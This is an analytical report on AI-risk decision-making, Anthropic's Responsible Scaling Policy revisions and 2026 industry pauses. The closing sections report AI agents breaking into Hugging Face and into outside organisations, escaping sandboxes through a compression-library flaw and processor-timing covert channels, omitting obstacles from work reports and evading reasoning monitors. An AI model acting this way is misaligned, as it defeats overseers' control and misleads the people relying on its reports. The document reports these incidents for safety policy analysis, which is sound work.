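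So far the example has treated every catastrophe as equally bad. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes loss of control as likely to end in human extinction, whereas people might survive under a permanent dictatorship and still have lives worth living. Suppose an actor judges concentrated power to be half as bad as losing control. The licensing rule removes three points of the worse risk and adds four points of the other, which count as only two, so the rule is a net gain. If we ignore the small chance that both catastrophes happen, the rule is worthwhile as long as concentrated power is less than three-quarters as bad as losing control. Someone who considers permanent tyranny as bad as extinction would reject the rule, given the same probabilities.

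### What experts expect mitigation to achieve

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they had relevant knowledge, so each risk received between 34 and 163 judgements.

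For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is a much lower threshold than a lasting loss of humanity's control over its future.

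| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts expected mitigation to reduce all 24 risks. They expected the largest drops in dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, about ten percentage points each, followed by weapons and cyberattacks (nine) and misalignment (eight). They still put five risks above 10% after mitigation: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation.

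Saeri and colleagues point out that a larger risk has more room to fall, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Competitive dynamics fell by more than half, while power centralisation, which started slightly higher, fell by only about two-fifths. One panel member called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", since AI developers are often the best placed to capture the technology's benefits.

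Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures as if the risks were independent. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, so that calculation would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85% or more (1 − 0.9^18). But they did not ask for a joint probability, and they think the outcomes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, if an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, the attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

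The individual figures may also be too high. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the risk by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though for a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

The mitigation scenario is also less useful to an actor deciding whether to move alone, because it assumes that organisations and governments in general make an effort, which is close to assuming that rivals follow. The experts did not judge particular measures or their side effects, so their answers do not show that any one measure would lower all 24 risks.

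### Including the rivals' response

Suppose that doing nothing leaves the total risk at 10%. A unilateral step would lower it to 4% if rivals followed, but raise it to 11% if they did not, because a less careful developer would take the lead. If r is the chance that rivals follow, the expected risk after the step is:

4r + 11(1 − r) = 11 − 7r per cent

This is below 10% if r is greater than one in seven, or about 14%. The step is worth taking even if rivals will probably ignore it, because it lowers risk by six percentage points when they follow and raises it by only one when they don't.

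More generally, the break-even chance that rivals follow is h/(h + b), where h is the increase in risk if nobody follows and b is the reduction if rivals do. If the step raised the risk to 16% when nobody followed, h would be 6 percentage points and the break-even chance would be one half. If the step lowered the risk even when nobody followed, it would be worth taking whatever rivals did. A measure is robust if it lowers total risk under every plausible assumption about what others do.

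In this calculation, r should be the chance that rivals slow down because of the step. If they were likely to slow down anyway, doing nothing would leave the risk below 10%, and the step would deserve less credit. Rivals may also slow down only partly, as in Gan's race model, so a fuller estimate would include several degrees of response.

### Measures that work only in combination

Measures can affect each other too. Suppose that measure A is better security against the theft of AI models, and measure B gives outside inspectors access to models before release. With invented numbers, the total risk might be:

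| | Without B (inspection) | With B (inspection) |
|---|---|---|
| Without A (security) | 20% | 21% |
| With A (security) | 19% | 14% |

Inspection lowers the risk by five points because inspectors catch dangerous models. But without good security, inspectors' accounts and computers give thieves new ways in, which adds six points. Good security prevents that increase and removes one point of existing theft risk.

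Security alone lowers the risk by one percentage point and inspection alone raises it by one, but together they lower it by six. The interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. That sum is zero here, so the interaction is six percentage points of extra risk reduction. Anyone who assessed inspection alone would reject it, even though adding it once security is in place lowers the risk by another five points.

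Measures that help each other in this way are complements. Substitutes do the same job, so the second adds little. For example, two filters that block dangerous requests might each lower the risk from 20% to 16% alone, but only to 15% together, because they catch mostly the same requests.

When two measures are complements, the order in which a developer adopts them matters. Improving security first lowers the risk from 20% to 19%, and adding inspection then lowers it to 14%. Starting with inspection raises the risk to 21% until the developer improves security, and the risk stays there if the developer runs out of money or changes its mind. A developer that judges proposals one at a time and considers inspection first will reject it, and will stop at 19% unless it reconsiders inspection after improving security.

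Different actors often control the two measures. A government might be able to require inspection but have to rely on companies for security. In this example, requiring inspection lowers the expected risk if there is more than a one-in-six chance that the companies improve their security.

### Five ways to decide

Even with good estimates of each outcome, people can disagree about how to choose between options. For example, a developer might be able to take only one of the options below, and its rivals may be willing to pause if it does, or they may keep racing. Regret is the risk under the chosen option minus the risk under the option that would have been best, given what the rivals did.

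| Option | Risk if rivals would answer a pause | Risk if rivals race on | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 10% | 10% | 6 points |
| Improve security | 9% | 9% | 5 points |
| Pause briefly, and extend the pause only if rivals join | 5% | 10% | 1 point |
| Commit to a long pause | 4% | 11% | 2 points |

A developer that minimises expected risk should improve security if the chance that others will reciprocate is below 20%, pause briefly if it is between 20% and 50%, and commit to a long pause if it is above 50%. But nobody knows this probability. Informed people could easily put it anywhere between 10% and 60%, so a developer can choose the estimate that justifies what it already wants to do.

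Under the dominance rule, which doesn't use probabilities, the developer takes a step only if it raises none of the four risks, whatever the rivals do. The rule allows better security but not the long pause. It also forbids the brief pause if, with rivals racing on, the total stays at 10% only because a lower risk of losing control offsets a higher risk of concentrated power. The rule protects against well-meant harm, but it would forbid the brief pause even if rivals were almost certain to join and the total risk would halve. Almost every measure that does much good also has some bad effects, so a developer that followed this rule strictly would mostly carry on as before.

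Under minimax regret, the developer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the brief pause. This is sensible when the developer has no idea what its rivals will do. But it would still pick the pause if it knew there was only a 1% chance of them joining, even though the pause would then leave an expected risk of 9.95%, compared with 9% for better security.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the answer minimax regret gives. Suppose the list included a permanent shutdown, with a risk of 1% if rivals joined and 20% if they raced on. The shutdown would have the largest regret, at 11 points. But adding it would raise the brief pause's largest regret to four points and the long pause's to three, so the developer would now choose the long pause.

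Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision-making for cases of deep uncertainty, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely future events are or how actions lead to consequences. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe how analysts test a proposed plan by running a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions. The analysts then look for the conditions that distinguish futures where the plan fails from those where it succeeds, and change the plan to cope with them.

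Analysts used the method to help a water agency in Southern California that had drawn up a long-term plan without considering climate change. In 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20% more than originally estimated. The analysts traced these failures to three conditions occurring together: less rain, less of it reaching the aquifers, and climate change affecting imported water more than expected. Failures fell to about 30 when the plan kept the same early investments but was checked every five years and adjusted if a gap opened between supply and demand. The agency chose a version of this approach with extra recycling and water storage, which failed in 25 of the 200 futures.

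Another RAND analysis had to account for an actor whose response was hard to predict, a future US Congress. In 2007, Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied this assumption and 16 others, and found that the guarantee saved money over a very wide range of them. Estimates of what a pause in AI development would achieve can be wrong in the same way if they assume that rivals won't respond at all, or that they will cooperate fully.

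An analyst applying the method to the developer's choice would start with the long pause, find that it does badly when rivals keep racing, and arrive at something like the brief pause with a condition for extending it. But the water agency had a tested type of model for how rain becomes supply, and nobody has an equivalent for AI catastrophe. Analysts also decide which futures to include. Counting the futures in which a plan fails implicitly treats them as equally likely, and a plan that performs acceptably in 195 of 200 futures can still result in extinction in the other five.

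Some people try to keep options open by favouring steps that they can reverse and that leave time to learn. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), RAND's Frelinger and Mueller argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding disaster whatever course the technology takes, and preserve as many long-term options as it can. They argue against trying either to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down.

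In the developer's case, this favours the brief pause over the long, binding one. But rivals might be less likely to answer a brief pause, because it is easier to end. If they had a 30% chance of answering the binding pause and a 10% chance of answering the brief one, the expected risk would be 8.9% with the binding pause and 9.5% with the brief one. Waiting can also close off options. A government that puts off regulating until it understands AI better may find that the companies have become too powerful to regulate.

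### When any one of several actors can go ahead

Some objections apply to unilateral steps even when the actor is sincere and has weighed the risks carefully. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of people who care only about the common good. Any one of them can do something that affects everybody, and each estimates its value with some random error. If the action is in fact harmful and each of N people has a chance p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

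1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten actors each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the person who most overestimates the action's value decides whether it goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

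Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the least cautious group may decide the outcome for everybody. This is a serious objection to any step that one actor can impose on everyone and cannot take back. For example, a laboratory might publish a powerful open-weight model to prevent a monopoly, or describe a dangerous technique to warn people about it. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a research team that releases an AI system with biological skills in the hope of saving lives.

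The objection is much weaker against a pause, because a company that delays its own model does not prevent its rivals from releasing theirs. It may even support restraint. Bostrom and colleagues show that the same problem arises when a goal requires everyone's participation, so that any one member can spoil it. If safety depends on every developer holding back a certain kind of system, the developer that most underestimates the danger can undo the others' restraint by releasing one.

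They suggest that members of the group share their evidence, vote, or leave the decision to an existing institution. If they cannot communicate, each can require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one of their examples, with two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54 times the typical error (one standard deviation). With four actors, the estimate should exceed the full typical error. An actor that is alone in favouring a step should take that as a sign that it may have overestimated the benefits.

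In the model, everyone wants the best for the world, so the others' refusal is evidence against the action. But AI companies also decline safety measures because they are expensive, and such refusals are weak evidence of whether the measures would work. The 65% figure also assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. Developers read the same research and hire from each other, and if all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 10%.

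Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied the majority, and most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have opposed his leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from some excess of independence. Neither reply settles how much independence is right for AI developers, whose industry rewards boldness.

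### Effects that nobody can foresee

A more radical objection is that the distant effects of any step may be far larger than those an actor can estimate. A pause changes who founds which company, who wins which election, and eventually who is born. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that such effects probably outweigh the foreseeable ones, but argues that many of them need not affect a decision. If we have no more reason to expect a future dictator from pausing than from carrying on, the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value.

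She is more troubled by what she calls complex cluelessness. This arises when there are some reasons to think one option would have much better long-run effects, other reasons to think its alternative would, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but saving lives also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population.

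Many steps to reduce AI risk lower one risk and raise another. A pause, for example, allows time for safety research but may give an authoritarian government the lead. These two results are so different in kind that there is no reason to assume their long-run effects balance.

Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position should keep a set of probabilities in mind rather than settle on one. Suppose that a developer can justify any probability of reciprocity between 5% and 40%. The step that leads to a 4% risk if rivals follow and 11% if they do not then has an expected risk between 8.2% and 10.65%, compared with 10% for doing nothing. The step therefore lowers expected risk under some of these probabilities and raises it under others.

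Under a permissive rule, the developer may choose either option, since neither is worse under every probability in the set. Under a strict rule, it may choose neither, because each is worse under at least one of them. A third view is that it is indeterminate which option is permissible, and Greaves finds this more promising as an explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

She is not sure that the problem is as deep as it feels. People choosing a career and governments deciding whether to go to war also face conflicting reasons with no agreed way to weigh them, and most use their judgement without becoming paralysed. She also allows that the orthodox reply, that a rational person should just settle on a probability and act on it, may be correct. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness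 is a worse problem than she believes.

Cluelessness is no reason to carry on as before, because the distant effects of racing ahead are as hard to foresee as those of a pause. It does make options that depend less on disputed estimates more attractive. In the developer's example, improving security leaves a lower risk than carrying on whether the chance of reciprocity is 5% or 40%, so the developer can prefer it without deciding which figure is right. The developer cannot rule out that better security will have some terrible consequence a century from now, but it has no more reason to expect one from better security than from leaving its models easy to steal.

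## A promise to stop: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a policy promising to stop scaling up its models whenever it could not make them safe enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had adopted similar policies by March 2026, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had built on them. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, having never paused under it.

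### How the 2023 policy worked

The Responsible Scaling Policy based the precautions Anthropic had to take on what its models could do. The company named dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and treated each as a threshold that required safeguards against misuse and theft. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Staff tested new models at regular intervals. If a model was about to cross a threshold without the required safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until the safeguards were ready.

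The policy first had a large effect in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer show convincingly that its models would not help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. It therefore applied the ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous requests, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, which make models harder to steal.

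In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was many people getting unguarded access to a model, and that a jailbreak (prompting that gets around a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this. That may be correct, but Anthropic still relaxed a requirement just as it was about to apply.

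From the start, the promise to pause had an exception for reckless rivals. Williams and Freund quote the 2023 version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a malicious rival's reckless scaling made a global catastrophe imminent and AI could help prevent it. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

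The opening of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gave little sign of how much depended on this exception. It still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

### What Anthropic promises in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those the company thinks every frontier developer should take.

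| Capability of the AI system | What Anthropic will do regardless of rivals | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helps expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security close to RAND's level SL4, a standard for resisting theft by states |
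| Could commit sabotage inside an organisation that relies on it | Report on the system's abilities and tendencies and on how the company monitors it | A strong argument that the system will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automates the work of top research teams, including in AI | Complete ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test alignment, and publish the findings | A strong argument that neither states, nor company insiders up to the chief executive, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

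Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations on basic weapons and on sabotage. On automated research, it writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". Its firm promises are therefore weakest for the most dangerous systems. In its May 2026 roadmap, Anthropic (2026) called it plausible that its models would reach the automated research level as soon as early 2027.

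Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals but doesn't consider them hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports the results of some of them. One goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them, and the company met it about three months early. On the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, its automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other.

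Another goal concerned keeping the Claude models in line with Anthropic's published principles for them, and had a target date of 1 October. Anthropic retired it on 19 October, after testing its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the principles, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. In the October roadmap, Anthropic added a goal to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

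Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, it must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It may argue that its models add little risk because rivals' models are just as dangerous. But if that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must describe how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to promote regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board, must then approve the report.

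Version 3.0 required Anthropic to show an outside reviewer a nearly complete report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate research, and the public version left out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticism.

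### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Both remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors and concern highly capable models. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader slows down while its rival catches up.

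Anthropic will also delay if its precautions are worse than its competitors' and it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument for safety. If just one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

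In the appendix, Anthropic makes no promise for the case that worries it most, in which a careless rival is close behind or ahead, or for the case in which it can't tell how careful its rivals are. Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the old default. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others fell short. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. So when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, the policy now favours carrying on, where it once favoured stopping.

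Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, which allowed for delays like the one in November. In version 3.2, it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, it narrowed the definition of the more serious biological threat.

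Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a new test for automated research. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. It will not consider the threshold crossed if AI makes research much faster but other factors slow progress by the same amount. Both promises to delay depend on this threshold because it also defines a highly capable model. Anthropic also stopped giving fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance in this version, and instead promised them to at least 200 employees.

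### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's official explanation is that the old policy ignored a collective-action problem. If one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

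Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the original idea with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that the old promise would soon have required Anthropic to pause development, possibly for years, or to restrict its models so severely that the effect would be similar, which he considers unwise. The next safety levels implied protecting models against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would require this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no other way to achieve that security in time.

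Karnofsky also doubts that such a pause would persuade anyone else to stop. Nine months after Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards, and despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk from those models was high. A company can spend a long time unable to show whether a model is safe or dangerous. Karnofsky expects that outsiders would mostly see a company that paused during that time as raising a false alarm.

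Another argument is that a threshold distorts a company's judgement if crossing it could halt the business, because the staff who assess its models then have a reason to find that none has crossed it. This pressure is greatest when the evidence is ambiguous, as it increasingly was. Two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an existing threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out confidently was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. There is no evidence that the judgement was wrong, but outsiders had little means of checking it.

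Version 3.0 reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. Anthropic still has to bring in outside reviewers, and may have to delay, if it decides that a model is highly capable. If Karnofsky's argument about the old thresholds is right, that decision is likely to face some of the same pressure.

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without the old policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. He is less sure that the policy improved security, and worries that the focus on preventing model theft drew effort away from many ordinary improvements. More generally, he thinks a company should seek the most risk reduction for each unit of harm to its business, and that rigid promises made years ahead often fail to achieve this.

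This is a reasonable account of why Anthropic could not keep the promise and remain a leading developer. Whether the world is safer as a result also depends on how much better Anthropic is than whoever would replace it, and Karnofsky and his colleagues are not neutral judges of that.

### The case against

Mowshowitz accepts much of this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its word later, but he objects that it let people rely on the promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic in the AI safety community, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company. Some employees had publicly rebuked people who doubted that it would force a pause. People decided where to work and whom to support partly because of these assurances.

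Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision and that he never regarded a voluntary pause as one of its main goals. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

A promise to stop matters to rivals and regulators only if it will hold when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic withdrew its promise as that moment approached, so they have less reason to trust the next one. Mowshowitz expects the change to make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety and to encourage those who want to move ahead regardless. He also argues that the old exception seemed meant only for emergencies, whereas Anthropic is now willing to be the first to cross dangerous thresholds. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, he points out that Anthropic promises to make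 a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one.

A promise like this can influence others. While Anthropic's was in force, other companies and several legislatures followed its example on publishing thresholds, testing for them and naming safeguards. There is much less evidence that Anthropic persuaded any rival to accept a long pause, which would have been the hardest part for them.

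Williams and Freund were critical of version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception later, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the third because they think the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much its own models added to the danger. They value the Risk Reports, particularly for covering models that the public can't use, and note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

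They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because releasing a model after publishing a report that admits a high risk will attract less scrutiny than breaking a promise to pause would have. They add that Anthropic could have promised more without falling behind, such as a minimum number of staff for its roadmap goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

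Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it had. Later that year, Anthropic proposed a federal law in June and Amodei called for slower progress in September. Karnofsky does not see the race as a coordination problem and does not think it plausible that other developers would slow down in the same way.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

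Anthropic's main competitors also had exceptions before version 3.0. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

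Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry because they would do society little good unless all relevant developers used them. It wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar safeguards. It set no minimum level of safeguards and didn't specify any event that would release it from its commitments.

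Of these clauses, OpenAI's most limits the effect of a rival's carelessness, at least on paper. A developer that must stay safer than the rival it is responding to can lower its standards only part of the way to the rival's level, although several developers with the same clause could still lower theirs in turn, a little at a time. Anthropic's 2024 exception applied earlier, when a rival was only about to cross a threshold, and did not require Anthropic to stay safer than that rival. Google DeepMind's approach is closest to Anthropic's version 3.0, which came a year later.

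Outsiders have little control over how the three companies apply their clauses. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes how Google DeepMind and OpenAI assign these decisions to internal councils and advisory groups, with OpenAI's group reporting to the company's leadership and a board committee.

### Which promises are worth making

Anthropic's experience suggests that a company acting alone will keep unconditional promises mainly when doing so is easy. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it kept its promise to maintain ASL-3 protections, which it had already built. It withdrew a more demanding promise, to secure its models against states, before it had to fulfill it. Easy promises can still reduce risk directly, even if they do little to persuade rivals.

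A conditional promise commits the company to less than an unconditional one and gives rivals a reason to be more cautious, since Anthropic would then have to be more cautious too. It works only if the condition can be met and others can check whether it has been. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors requires strong evidence about all of them. If there were five competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of providing such evidence, the chance that all five would provide it would be 33% (0.8⁵). A promise that took effect in stages, as each major competitor joined, would depend less on any one of them.

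A company that misses a goal it has merely stated risks little more than embarrassment. That risk was enough to get Anthropic to build its jailbreak-finding system ahead of schedule, but not to finish its alignment goal as first written. Stated goals seem to work best when many people inside a company already want the result and need help coordinating. There is little reason to expect a stated goal to make a company hold back a profitable model.

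Anthropic's board can amend all of these promises after consulting the Trust. In 2023, Anthropic gave no one else the power to enforce its promise to stop, and it did not arrange to forfeit anything valuable if it broke the promise.

### Four-risk account

The table covers a promise like the one Anthropic made in 2023, assuming the company keeps it and stops whenever its models become too capable for their safeguards. "Rivals follow" means that every other frontier developer, including those in China, makes the same promise and keeps it.

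| Risk | If rivals follow | If rivals do not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Falls, because developers build more dangerous systems only once they have the safeguards | Not settled: the company's own systems are safer, but a less careful rival may take the lead |
| Misuse | Falls, because every leading model has strong protection against jailbreaks and theft | Changes little once a rival offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards |
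| Concentration of power | Changes little, because the leading companies face the same limits | Probably rises, because fewer companies compete at the frontier |
| War between states | Probably falls, because each government has less reason to fear a sudden breakthrough by the other | Changes little while other companies in the same country keep the lead; not settled if a foreign rival takes it |

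## The pauses and delays of 2026 and what competitors did

In 2026, the year Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back training runs and finished models. The delays lasted from eleven days to about four months and give some evidence of how AI companies behave when a competitor slows down.

### OpenAI, August to November

OpenAI's delays began after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a breach it disclosed on 21 July. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then let those tasks resume one at a time. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. Fiegerman (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards over cyber* that OpenAI paused any internal work on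 Astra that did not meet its new security rules.

OpenAI announced a broader pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the break-in and Astra's hacking skills. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also widened its automatic monitoring. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they must pause the activity that caused it. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

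ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that Altman wanted the whole industry to coordinate on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI acted independently. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. On a call with reporters that day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that developers must be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" when they lack confidence in safety (The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*).

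A second pause came on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and restarted on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. They found several ways out, including a previously unknown flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. In one experiment, agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in processor timing, with no network connection between them.

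OpenAI's September pause was short, but it changed how the company trains its frontier models. They now train without internet access and practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. A longer pause that changed nothing else might have achieved less.

On 28 September news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI did sell GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model in the same series. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, priced 20% below GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

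Mowshowitz quotes the release's safety document in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI rated the new model Critical for cybersecurity and High for its ability to improve AI systems, a level none of its public models had reached. OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards yet. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of poor reporting to users, and the extra seven weeks do not seem to have fully solved that problem.

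### Anthropic, February to November

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. In October, Amodei wrote that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches). For several weeks over the summer, Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. It disclosed the pause on 31 August, a month after revealing that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

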